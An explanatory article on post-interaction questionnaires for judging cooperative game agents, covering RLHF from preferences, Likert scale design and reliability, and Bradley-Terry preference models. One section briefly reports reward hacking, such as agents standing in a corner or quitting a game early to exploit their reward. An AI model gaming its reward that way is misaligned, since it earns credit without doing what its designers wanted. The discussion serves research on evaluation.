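# Post-interaction questionnaires as a signal for training and evaluating AI agents

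## Learning from people's judgements of an agent, and why they are asked afterwards

A post-interaction questionnaire is a set of questions about an AI agent that people answer after playing, talking or working with it. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in a game, a conversation or a task. The questionnaire can be a single question about which of two agents a person preferred, or as many as a dozen statements about trust, teamwork and effort. Researchers mostly use the answers to evaluate agents, alongside any score the task records. They can also train an agent on the answers by turning them into a number and having a learning algorithm adjust the agent to increase it.

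This kind of training is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning whose objective comes from people instead of from a formula that an engineer wrote in advance. RLHF is best known for its use in training large language models, but much of the work on agents as partners has been done in games.

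### Two partners in one kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that is now a common test environment. Two chefs share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The kitchens are deliberately awkward. In the Coordination Ring layout, for example, the chefs block each other unless they circulate in the same direction.

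Suppose a person cooks for one minute with Partner A and one minute with Partner B, then answers an on-screen question about which partner was better. Both rounds end with five soups. The person picks Partner B, which stepped aside whenever the two chefs met, over Partner A, which always walked clockwise and never gave way.

Each partner has a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. In the notation of Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, this is π(a | o), the probability of taking action *a* after observing *o*. Each round leaves behind a trajectory τ, the full record of situations and actions from the first step to the last. The reward r(s, a) is the number that designers train a learning agent to make as large as possible, and here it is 20 for a delivery and zero for everything else. Summing it over the trajectory gives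 the return:

R(τ) = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

The factor γ makes later rewards count for a little less. Without this discounting, A and B both have a return of 100, so the game's reward doesn't explain the person's answer. One way to account for it is to train a reward model on human judgements. This model assigns a reward to an agent's behaviour, ideally a higher one to B's sidestep than to A's stubbornness.

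People can prefer one agent to another even when the two achieve similar scores. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021), 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with different agents. After every two rounds, they rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred. One agent had trained with a model that imitated human play, and another had trained in a population of 32 agents that all learned together. The number of dishes that people delivered with these two agents did not differ significantly, but people preferred the one that had trained with the human imitation (p = 0.003). Carroll and colleagues could not have found such a preference in their user study two years earlier, because they measured only reward and each of their 60 participants played with a single agent.

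### When nobody can write down the reward

A designer could try to change the game's reward until it favours Partner B. But if the designer adds a large enough penalty for collisions, the agent's best policy is to stand in a corner, where it avoids nearly all of them. An agent could exploit a bonus for stepping aside in a similar way. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem as reward hacking, where an agent exploits loopholes in the reward to earn a lot of it without doing what anybody wanted. One of their examples is an agent that quits a game early to avoid negative rewards.

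A reward without loopholes can still fail to match what a particular person wants. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where making tomato soup takes many extra moves. A player who dislikes onions may reasonably make tomato soup anyway. An agent trained only with onion-cooking partners ruined that plan.

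People like some things about a partner that the score doesn't measure. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) gave 116 people three versions of an *Overcooked* partner. Before the round began, players could encourage or discourage habits in the first version, such as delivering dishes. The second version's settings were fixed and visible, and the third's were hidden. With the score held constant statistically, people rated the controllable partner 1.39 points more enjoyable than the hidden one on a 21-step scale, which is close to the 1.23-point increase associated with each extra dish delivered.

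A designer probably wouldn't have guessed that exchange rate beforehand. People can supply it by saying which partner they liked, without knowing any formula.

### Learning a reward from short clips

The most direct way to use such judgements is to have a person hand out reward as the agent acts. An earlier system called TAMER came close to this: a person watched the agent and rated its behaviour, and the system learned a reward from the ratings. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their alternative ran three processes side by side:

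1. The agent acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated its policy to increase the reward that a reward model predicted.
2. The system cut pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories and showed them to a person. The person picked the better clip, called it a tie or declined to compare them.
3. The researchers' software refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in total reward into a probability of being preferred.

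On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. Results were weaker on seven Atari games. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of the games, but the one playing *Qbert* never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. The method also worked where no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

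When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The early comparisons gave poor guidance about behaviour that the agent discovered only later. Questionnaires that people fill in once, about one version of an agent, could fail in the same way if a designer keeps training against them.

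### Watching an agent and working with one

The contractors who compared clips were observers. They read one or two sentences about the goal, then judged hundreds or thousands of pairs, spending three to five seconds on each. The *Overcooked* player produced half of the trajectory being judged. An observer who sees a one-second clip of two chefs facing each other in a corridor can tell that neither is moving, but the player knows who was trying to get past, for how long, and how much longer it took to go round. One of Strouse and colleagues' participants wrote that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way". Neither experiment tested how often observers and players would disagree about the same recording.

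Judging an agent by interacting with it is slow. Sessions in the study by Strouse and colleagues lasted 31 minutes on average and yielded ten comparisons. Including instructions, each comparison took about three minutes, roughly forty to sixty times as long as a contractor needed to compare a pair of clips. Each answer also covers 600 time steps, with no indication of which ones mattered. Christiano and colleagues found a mild form of this trade-off, in which longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. They also estimated that earlier methods, which had people compare whole trajectories, needed about ten times as much human time per data point. A questionnaire at the end of a session is an extreme case of the same trade-off.

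A player's judgement of an agent also reflects how the player behaved. Two people who rate the same agent have experienced different trajectories, because each played differently and the agent responded to that.

### Why the questions come at the end

Researchers question people afterwards mainly because the score doesn't directly measure trust or ease of teamwork. *Overcooked* scores the team as a whole, and people compensate for bad partners. Carroll and colleagues noticed that players learned an agent's fixed routes during a round and got out of its way. The team still delivered soups and scored points for them, but this depended on the human doing all the adapting.

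The clearest evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give only a limited number of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021), 29 people played three games with each of two agents, without being told which was which. The agents were SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and Other-Play, which was trained by reinforcement learning to work with unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but people favoured SmartBot on all seven of the final questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. The three participants who had reached 24 out of 25 points with Other-Play all gave the strongest possible preference for SmartBot, though one of them had totalled 70 points with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

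In other studies, people's preferences match the scores more closely. In a first experiment by McDonald and Gonzalez, 59 people compared two *Overcooked* partners in five kitchens, and they preferred the higher-scoring type of agent in the four kitchens where it had a clear lead. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) reports three partners with mean rewards of 476, 370 and 356, and 48 out of 66 people ranked the top scorer first. A questionnaire probably adds least when one agent is that far ahead. But *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found no noteworthy effect of either player's score on which of two agents people chose. The gap between the human's score and the AI's score did predict their choices, and people tended to prefer agents that kept it small.

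Cost is much of the remaining reason for asking people afterwards. Strouse and colleagues paid participants an average of $10.74 per session, most of it as a bonus for dishes served. They already needed those sessions to measure how well the agents scored with people, and the preference question added only one screen after every second round.

Asking between rounds also avoids interrupting the task. *Overcooked* runs at several steps per second, and a round may last only 45 seconds, as it did in McDonald and Gonzalez's first experiment. A question in the middle would stop the cooking and change the trajectory that the researchers want to assess. So they wait for a break, though they choose different ones. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people rated each partner after every round, on statements such as "The agent frequently got in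 my way." In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), the survey followed each four-minute game. Participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) played three different kitchens with one partner before answering for all three together.

The same questionnaire can be used across tasks whose scores can't be compared. Five soups and 18 Hanabi points have no common unit, but people can rate "I trusted this partner" after either game. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) examines two such sets of questions about cooperation and teaming, using data from 409 people in three studies with different applications. In the Hanabi study, 94 people played two rounds with each of three partners: another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. Their ratings of the two agents can therefore be compared with their ratings of a human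 partner.

The last reason for asking people afterwards is that training takes far more rounds than anyone could rate live. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion time steps. At 300 steps to a one-minute round, that is about 3.3 million rounds, or more than six years of continuous play. Their 114 participants played about 2,280 rounds in total. Researchers therefore usually train agents without people and bring people in afterwards. Strouse and colleagues, Sarkar and colleagues, and McDonald and Gonzalez all trained their agents in simulation, asked people only about the finished agents, and did not use the answers to change them. Strouse and colleagues did suggest using human preference data to fine-tune agents or filter them before release. A reward model makes that feasible, since people answer a limited number of questions and the model then scores the millions of rounds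 they never see. Kaufmann and colleagues consider RLHF practical partly because the agent does not have to wait for feedback and the human does not have to be present continuously.

### Two meanings of "baseline"

Questionnaire results can be a baseline in the sense of a measure that researchers routinely report beside the task score, though in machine learning the word usually means an older agent that a new one has to beat. Siu and colleagues concluded in 2021 that evaluations should include people's subjective judgements as well as task performance. The 2026 *Overcooked* study with 66 participants does this, reporting mean reward and the share of first choices in one table.

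"Baseline" can also mean the reference against which researchers test other signals of human judgement. The same group used its questionnaire this way in a larger Hanabi experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). They computed metrics from task performance, information theory and game theory that required no human participants. They then had 241 people play with the agents and checked which metrics correlated with their questionnaire answers.

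When researchers report questionnaire answers beside the agent's score, a gap between the two is a finding about the agent, as with Other-Play. When they use the answers as the reference for judging another signal, the same gap counts against that signal, even if it arose because a participant was tired or had forgotten the first round. Random noise in the answers also limits the correlation that any signal can be expected to reach with them, even one that tracks people's real opinion perfectly.

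## How a post-interaction questionnaire is written, given and scored

How noisy the answers are depends partly on choices that researchers make before anyone plays. They pick a quality to measure, write or borrow questions about it, decide when to ask them and settle on a way to combine the answers. Four questionnaires from 2026 show how much these choices vary:

| Source | What people rate | Answer options | When they answer |
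|---|---|---|---|
| *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* | Seven separate statements, on adaptation, frustration, enjoyment and so on | 5 | After every episode |
| *Beyond Partner Diversity* | Fluency, trust, work balance, satisfaction | 5 | After three kitchens with one partner |
| *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* | Coordination, predictability, adaptability, division of roles, the player's own experience, overall teamwork | 7 | After every episode, plus a ranking at the end |
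| *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* | How cooperative the partner seemed, and how much the pair felt like a team | 6 | In its Hanabi study, after two games with one partner |

### Choosing and wording the questions

Psychologists call a quality such as trust a construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers infer it from answers to several questions, which many of them take from earlier studies. The seven statements in the table's first row come from *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* by Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), who trained agents on a huge range of computer-generated kitchens. (Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first.) Reusing the statements is useful here because the later study retested that training method, and a new group of players could answer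 the same questions.

Four of the statements sound favourable: the agent adapted to the player, acted consistently, seemed human-like and was enjoyable to play with. Two are complaints that the agent got in the way and that its behaviour was frustrating. The last is an unfinished sentence about the agent's ability to coordinate, so it needs its own answer labels instead of a scale from disagree to agree. Adding up all seven answers would be a mistake, because an agent can do well on one quality and badly on another. Partner A in the kitchen example always walked clockwise and never gave way, so it deserves full marks for consistency and very low marks for adapting.

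Adaptability comes up often in this literature. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang et al., 2026) also reports that human partners found its agent more adaptive and reliable. Players can judge adaptation only from their own experience of whether the agent changed in response to what they did, so it is sensible to ask them about it.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* adapts its questionnaire's fluency items from Guy Hoffman's 2019 paper *Evaluating Fluency in Human–Robot Collaboration*. Fluency here means how smoothly the partners' actions fit together. In the *Overcooked* version, people rated statements such as "I worked fluently with AI teammates" and "You felt synchronized with your teammate's actions". The trust and satisfaction items extend a questionnaire from *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*. In games with two people and one AI, players also rated their human teammate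 on matching statements, which gave the researchers a reference point. Players rated the AI teammates lower on trust than the human ones.

Borrowed items need checking again after such changes. An item that worked for people handing parts to a robot arm may work less well for two chefs in a corridor, and rewording can introduce faults. The same questionnaire includes the statement that the AI teammates' actions were "reliable and predictable". Partner A is entirely predictable, but a player who keeps getting stuck behind it wouldn't call it reliable, so that player has no right answer to give. In *Four Years in Review*, a review of questionnaire practice in human-robot interaction, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) advise that each item should cover only one idea.

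As rules of thumb, Schrum and colleagues also recommend at least four items for a complex quality such as trust, about 40 items at most in total, and between five and nine answer options. They say researchers may want to leave out the neutral option after an interaction, because people should have formed an opinion by then. The six-option questionnaire in the table has no neutral option.

People also tend to agree with statements regardless of what they say. Schrum and colleagues describe an experiment in which 60% of participants agreed with a positively worded question, and 60% agreed with a negatively worded version. Mixing positively and negatively worded items reduces the effect on the total score, but the negatively worded items confuse some people and may make the scale less valid. Schrum and colleagues found the evidence too divided to make a recommendation. Using only positively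 worded items probably does little harm when the same people rate every agent, since a person who agrees readily will do so each time. It is riskier when different people rate different agents.

### Statements, comparisons and rankings

Rating statements is the most common format in these studies, but researchers can also ask people to compare two agents or rank several. Strouse and colleagues' five-point question was a comparison that recorded which partner people preferred and how strongly.

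*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* used both ratings and a ranking. Its 66 participants played a burrito-making game similar to *Overcooked*, in which each player sees only the area around their own character. Of these participants, 48 ranked the new agent first, 10 chose GAMMA and 8 chose GOAT. A ranking can't show whether people thought the top agent was good or just less bad than the others, but ratings can. On a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4, the new agent averaged 5.27 for overall teamwork, GAMMA 3.45 and GOAT 3.18.

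One person's 5 on a rating scale may be another person's 3, and someone who gives two agents the same rating may still prefer one of them. Asking people to compare or rank the agents can reveal that preference, and the result doesn't depend on how generously each person rates. However, it also forces people who have no preference to choose, unless the researchers allow ties.

The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents make three pairs, but six make 15, and for each pair the player must have just played with both agents or at least remember them well. Ranking six agents takes one question and implies an outcome for all 15 pairs, but the player has to remember all six at once. A ranking also hides inconsistency, because it can't show that a player prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Separate comparisons can reveal such a loop, which might mean that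 the player was guessing or valued different things each time.

The wording of the final question matters in every format. The burrito paper describes its ranking as ease of cooperation in one place and as overall collaboration experience in another. A partner that does all the work might rank high on ease of cooperation but low on overall experience.

### Running the session

Researchers give people time to practise before the rated games, so that the first agent isn't rated lower because the player hasn't learned the controls. The burrito study had a 19-step tutorial that ended with 60 seconds of free play. Participants in *Beyond Partner Diversity* could practise for as long as they liked.

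People keep improving after the practice and also get tired, so researchers vary the order of the agents. Three agents have six possible orders, and 66 people can cover each about 11 times. Six agents have 720 orders. The 73 participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* could cover about a tenth of those at most, so the researchers relied on random ordering to balance the effects of practice and tiredness. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, the order of the partners was random but the order of the three kitchens was fixed. The comparison between partners is therefore fair, but a difference between the first and last kitchen could be due to practice.

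Researchers normally hide which agent is which. The burrito game's screen showed only an anonymous partner, and players in *Beyond Partner Diversity* learned nothing about how the agents worked. In the Hanabi study from *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, participants played two games without knowing whether their partner was a person or a machine, but the researchers told them just before they answered the questionnaire. Knowing this could therefore change how they rated the partner, though not how they had played.

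Training the same method twice from different random starting points can produce agents with different habits. In the study with 73 participants, the software therefore drew each partner from a pool of eight agents trained in the same way, so that the average rating would describe the training method. This design is less useful for improving one particular agent because it collects fewer ratings of each.

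Researchers then choose whether to ask after each episode or once about several. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* recommends asking after each one, because a later answer may merge different experiences into a single judgement. In the one-on-one games in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, for example, each answer covered three kitchens, but the new agent scored significantly more than both rivals in only one of them. A high fluency rating could have come from any of the three.

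Asking more often adds little time to a session. A participant who responds to seven statements about each of six agents gives 42 answers. Schrum and colleagues put the average at two to three seconds per answer, so all 42 take about two minutes. The median session lasts 34 minutes, and participants spend nearly all of it playing.

### From answers to a score

A Likert item is one statement with ordered answers, and a Likert scale is a set of related items whose answers researchers sum or average. Many papers use "Likert scale" for the answer options alone, so a "five-point Likert scale" may be a single question. The distinction matters because one answer contains a lot of random error, such as from a misreading or a slip of the mouse, and these errors partly cancel out over several items. Several items can also cover more sides of a construct than one can.

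The answers to a single item are ordered, but they may not be evenly spaced. "Strongly agree" ranks above "agree", but nobody knows whether the step between them equals the step from "disagree" to "neutral". Suppose five people rate Partner A 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 out of 5, and rate Partner B 2, 2, 5, 5 and 5. Partner A has the higher mean, 4.0 against 3.8. If the top answer were worth 6 instead of 5, Partner B would lead with 4.4. Partner B has the higher median in both cases, because the median depends only on the order of the answers.

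For this reason Schrum and colleagues advise reporting medians for single items and using non-parametric tests, which work with ranks and make fewer assumptions about how the data are distributed. The burrito study used two such tests. The Friedman test is based on how each person's ratings ordered the three agents. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, used to compare two agents at a time, also ranks the sizes of people's rating differences, so it still assumes that a two-point gap is bigger than a one-point gap anywhere on the scale.

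Schrum and colleagues consider it safer to treat the total of a multi-item scale as evenly spaced. The table below uses invented data to show how to compute that total. Five players rate Partner B from 1 to 7 on four statements: it adapted to me, it was easy to work with, it was reliable, and it got in my way. The last statement is negative, so the scorer subtracts each answer to it from 8 before adding up the total. Player 1's answer of 2 becomes 6.

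| Player | Adapted | Easy | Reliable | In my way (reversed) | Total | Scale score (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 23 | 5.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 18 | 4.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 3.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 | 2.75 |

Partner B's average scale score is 4.5. Whether it makes sense to combine the four items depends on their internal consistency, meaning how far people who answer high on one also answer high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha:

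α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here *k* is the number of items. If the items were uncorrelated, the variance of the totals would equal the sum of the item variances, and alpha would be zero. When the answers rise and fall together, the totals vary more and alpha approaches 1. In the table, each item has a variance of 2.5, so the sum is 10, and the totals have a variance of 31.5. Alpha is therefore 4/3 × (1 − 10/31.5), or 0.91. Researchers commonly accept 0.7 or more, though five players are far too few for a trustworthy estimate.

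Alpha is also a good way to catch mistakes. If the researcher forgot to reverse-score the complaint, the variance of the totals would fall to 11.5 and alpha to 0.17.

For a scale with only two items, researchers often use the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), where *r* is the correlation between the items. "Adapted" and "reliable" have a correlation of 0.8 in the table, which gives 0.89. For *k* items the formula becomes kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where *r* is the average correlation between them. With an average correlation of 0.3, four items give 0.63 and 14 items give 0.86. A high alpha can therefore mislead, because it can come from a long questionnaire whose items have fairly little in common or from a short one whose items are near-copies of each other.

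Alpha also doesn't measure whether a person would give the same answers tomorrow. A player in a bad mood may mark all four items down, which makes the items look more consistent. To measure stability, researchers have the same people rate the same agent twice and calculate how well the ratings agree. None of the four studies in the first table did this. It is harder with an agent than with a film or a photograph, because the second round is never quite the same as the first. The player has learned the agent's habits and behaves differently, and the agent responds to that new behavior. A changed rating could therefore be noise or reflect a real difference between the rounds.

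### Four years of Likert data in human-robot interaction

Schrum and colleagues checked how often researchers follow these practices. They went through the full papers from the main human-robot interaction conference between 2016 and 2019 and found 110 that used Likert-type questionnaires, more than half of all the papers. Only three of the 110 had both designed their scales properly and tested them properly. The most common problems were:

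| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Did not confirm that the data met the assumptions of the statistical test | 56% |
| Had at least one design fault, such as too few items or no reported alpha | 37% |
| Reported means and standard deviations for single items | 31% |
| Called a single item a Likert scale | 29% |
| Used tests such as the t-test on single items without checking for skewed answers or stating assumptions | 21% |
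| Measured a complex quality with fewer than four items | 18% |
| Tested several items for one hypothesis without correcting for the number of tests | 11% |

The headline figure probably overstates the problem. A paper could fail for not mentioning a check for normally distributed data, an omission that may not have affected its result. Schrum and colleagues cite simulations on both sides of the argument over using t-tests on single items. They also say that their review doesn't refute any paper's conclusions, and admit that they hadn't followed best practice in their own earlier work.

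The last row of the table is the most worrying, because these papers tested many items without correcting for multiple comparisons. When Schrum and colleagues applied a standard correction, an average of 40% of the results in each paper stopped being significant. This correction is strict, so some of the lost results may have been real.

Recent *Overcooked* studies run the same risk. Comparing one agent with five rivals on seven statements makes 35 comparisons. At the usual threshold of p < 0.05, one or two would come out significant by chance even if players saw no difference between the agents. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports its seven statements separately in this way, with mean ratings and Wilcoxon tests. The burrito study reversed the scores of its negative items, then averaged the items into six categories. That left 12 comparisons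 between the new agent and its two rivals, and all remained significant after correction.

### Building and validating a scale

A scale can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Validity is how well a scale measures what its designers intended, and validation means checking this. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* describes the validation of two new scales, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale and the Teaming Perception Scale.

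The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 15 statements in everyday language, based on eight characteristics of a good partner listed in earlier work on joint activity, such as making its intentions obvious, being dependable and responding to guidance. Each statement begins "I had the feeling that" and continues with, for example, "the agent was dependable" or "the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The nine items of the Teaming Perception Scale cover the team as a whole, the player's own contribution and the partner's contribution. Both scales have a version for human partners that changes only the word for the partner. The original scales were in German. The researchers translated them into English, had a bilingual speaker translate them back without seeing the originals, and revised seven passages where the meaning had changed.

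They then collected answers in three settings. One was the Hanabi study, with its human, rule-based and learned partners. In another, 182 people checked encyclopedia articles for errors with four versions of a chatbot, one of which didn't help with the task. In the third, 133 drivers rated Tesla's trip planner. The drivers answered only the cooperativity scale, because the researchers didn't think people could form a team with a trip planner.

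The researchers first checked whether each item worked. The Hanabi players rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, and were least confident when answering whether the partner could tell that the two of them had different approaches to the goal. That item was also only weakly related to the rest of the scale for two of the three partners, so the researchers dropped it and kept the other 14. It came from the same theory as the others and reads well, so without these data there would have been little reason to suspect it.

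The next step was factor analysis, which uses the correlations between items to estimate how many separate qualities they reflect. The cooperativity items mostly fitted a single quality. Two of the eight sets of ratings fell short of the usual standard, and the ratings of a chatbot that added sources without being asked fell well short. Alpha averaged 0.93 for the 14 cooperativity items and 0.91 for the three items about the team as a whole. But working backwards from these values with the Spearman-Brown formula gives an average correlation between items of about 0.49 for cooperativity and 0.77 for the team. The three team items, that the pair were a team, worked together and supported each other, are close to being one statement.

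To test validity, the researchers predicted that the person would rank first among the Hanabi partners, followed by the rule-based agent, whose rules came from human play, and then the learned agent, which had trained with only one partner. Average cooperativity scores followed this order, at 4.1, 3.7 and 2.4 out of 6.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the learned agent was so much worse that it scored worst on all 15 original items, including the one the researchers threw out. A single home-made question would probably have been enough to show this. The smaller gap between the person and the rule-based agent (p = 0.021) is a more demanding test, but the label could have affected that gap, since participants knew by then which partner was human.

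The researchers also compared the scale with established ones. As they had predicted, cooperativity scores correlated most strongly with ratings of the partner's competence (0.74 on average) and less strongly with ratings of its warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53). Even the weaker correlations are fairly high. People answered all the questionnaires in one sitting, so a general liking or dislike of the partner may have affected all their answers.

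The most useful result came from the part of the teaming scale that worked worst:

| Hanabi partner | Team as a whole | Own contribution | Partner's contribution | All nine items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 4.4 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Learned agent | 2.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

People rated their own contribution highly whichever partner they played with. With the learned agent, those who rated its competence lower tended to rate themselves higher. The researchers suspect that the three items about one's own contribution partly measure a stable tendency to see oneself favorably, although Hanabi also gives players little chance not to cooperate. Averaging all nine items makes the learned agent look better than it did on either of the other two parts of the questionnaire. If a designer used that average as a reward, a third of it would come from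 answers that hardly depended on the agent.

The alpha for all nine items doesn't reveal the problem. The researchers suggest reporting the nine-item average only when its alpha is at least 0.80, and in the Hanabi study it was between 0.81 and 0.86. But the three items about the player's own contribution had an average alpha of only 0.55 across the Hanabi and chatbot ratings. Researchers can therefore see the problem when they calculate the parts separately, which they also recommend.

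Items that researchers write themselves may be just as good as validated ones, but the researchers have to find out which items people can answer and which belong together. Items validated in one setting also may not work in another. For example, two of the teaming items ask about putting aside one's own goals for the partner, or the partner doing so in return, which made little sense in Hanabi because both players have the same goal. The paper advises a small pilot study with confidence ratings before each new use, even of its own scales. It does not compare the scores with task performance or with what people do, such as how often they follow or override an AI's suggestions, and this is an important check.

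## Estimating which agent people prefer from their answers

A scale score describes one agent at a time, but a designer usually has to choose between agents. To compare agents, researchers use a preference model, which gives the probability that a person prefers one agent to another. They fit the model to people's choices and can then check whether other measures, such as the task score or a rating of trust, also predict those choices.

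### The Bradley-Terry model

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to compare short clips, and it works the same way for whole agents. The model gives each agent a strength *q*, a positive number, and assumes that people choose in proportion to strength:

P(X over Y) = q(X) / (q(X) + q(Y))

The probability of the opposite choice is q(Y) / (q(X) + q(Y)). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of choosing X, which are q(X) / q(Y). If an agent's utility U is the natural logarithm of its strength, the ratio turns into a subtraction:

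log [P(X over Y) / P(Y over X)] = U(X) − U(Y)

So the log-odds of choosing X over Y equal the difference in their utilities. Solving for the probability gives:

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(X) − U(Y)))

Suppose the utility of Partner B, the cook that steps aside in the corridor, is 0.8 higher than that of the stubborn Partner A. Since e^0.8 is about 2.23, the odds of choosing B are 2.23 to 1, and the probability is 2.23 / 3.23, or about 0.69. A utility difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88.

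The probabilities depend only on the differences between the agents' utilities. Adding 5 to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually set one agent's utility to zero and measure the others relative to it. Like a ranking, the utilities therefore don't show whether any of the agents is good.

Differences in utility also add up. If people choose B over A with probability 0.69, and a third partner C over B with the same probability, then C's utility is 1.6 above A's and people should choose C over A with probability 0.83. So researchers don't need to test every pair, but the model can't represent preferences that run in a loop, such as B over A, C over B and A over C.

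Software fits the model by finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. With two agents, the estimated difference in utility is the logarithm of one agent's wins divided by its losses. If 69 people out of 100 choose B, the estimate is log(69/31), or 0.80. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 1.22, which corresponds to a probability of choosing B between 0.59 and 0.77, so even 100 choices give only a rough estimate of the preference. With more agents, the software adjusts the utilities until each agent's expected number of wins matches its actual number. If everybody chooses B, the estimate is infinite, and researchers have to add an assumption that limits extreme values.

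A single utility per agent also averages over people's preferences. If half the players strongly prefer agent A and the other half strongly prefer agent B, the model gives both agents the same utility, as it would if no player had a preference.

### Building utility from features

A utility of 0.8 doesn't explain why people prefer Partner B. For that, researchers replace each agent's utility with a weighted sum of its features. *Human-AI Collaboration* writes the result as:

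log [P(X over Y) / P(Y over X)] = β₀ + β₁(X₁ − Y₁) + β₂(X₂ − Y₂) + … + βₙ(Xₙ − Yₙ)

Here X is the agent the person met first, X₁ is the value of its first feature, and β₁ is the weight of that feature. The extra term β₀ allows for any advantage X has from being met first.

Suppose a partner's utility rises by 0.3 for each soup and falls by 0.2 each time the partner blocks the player. Both partners finished with five soups, so the soups cancel out. Partner A blocked the player six times and Partner B twice, so B's utility is higher by −0.2 × (2 − 6) = 0.8, which again gives B a 0.69 probability of being preferred. If going first adds 0.3 to a partner's utility, that probability rises to 0.75 when the player meets B first and falls to 0.62 when B is second.

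This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two agents. The features can come from a recording of the game, like the number of blocks, or from the questionnaire, like a rating of warmth. Researchers often report the odds ratio, e^β, instead of the weight β. An odds ratio of 2 means that one more unit of the feature doubles the odds of choosing an agent, and a ratio below 1 means that it lowers them.

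### Warmth, competence and score in Coins

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, asked whether people's impressions of an agent predict their preferences better than the points they earn with it do. They measured impressions of warmth, which concerns intentions, and competence, which is the ability to carry them out. Psychologists consider both basic to how people judge one another.

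Their participants played Coins, in which two players of different colours move around a small room and collect coins that match one player's colour or the other's. A player earns one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both players do best overall if each takes only coins of their own colour, though each can gain in the short term by taking every coin. Unlike in *Overcooked* and Hanabi, the partners' interests partly conflict.

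McKee and colleagues trained four agents by varying two settings. The first was how much weight an agent's training gave to the other player's reward. The selfish agents were trained only on their own reward and learned to take coins of both colours. The prosocial agents were trained to value both players' rewards equally and learned to leave the other player's coins alone. The second setting replaced half of an agent's actions with random ones. McKee and colleagues called these agents "trembling" and the others "steady".

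The 101 people in Study 1 each played 12 one-minute rounds, arranged so that they compared all six pairs of agents. They earned ten cents a point. After each round, they rated on five-point scales how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent their partner was. McKee and colleagues averaged the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. The two ratings in each score were highly consistent with each other. After every second round, people also said which of the last two partners they preferred, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B".

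Study 2 repeated this with 99 people. Each time someone picked up a coin, both players now got two more points than they would have before, so nobody could lose points. When a partner took the player's coin, the player got zero points instead of losing two.

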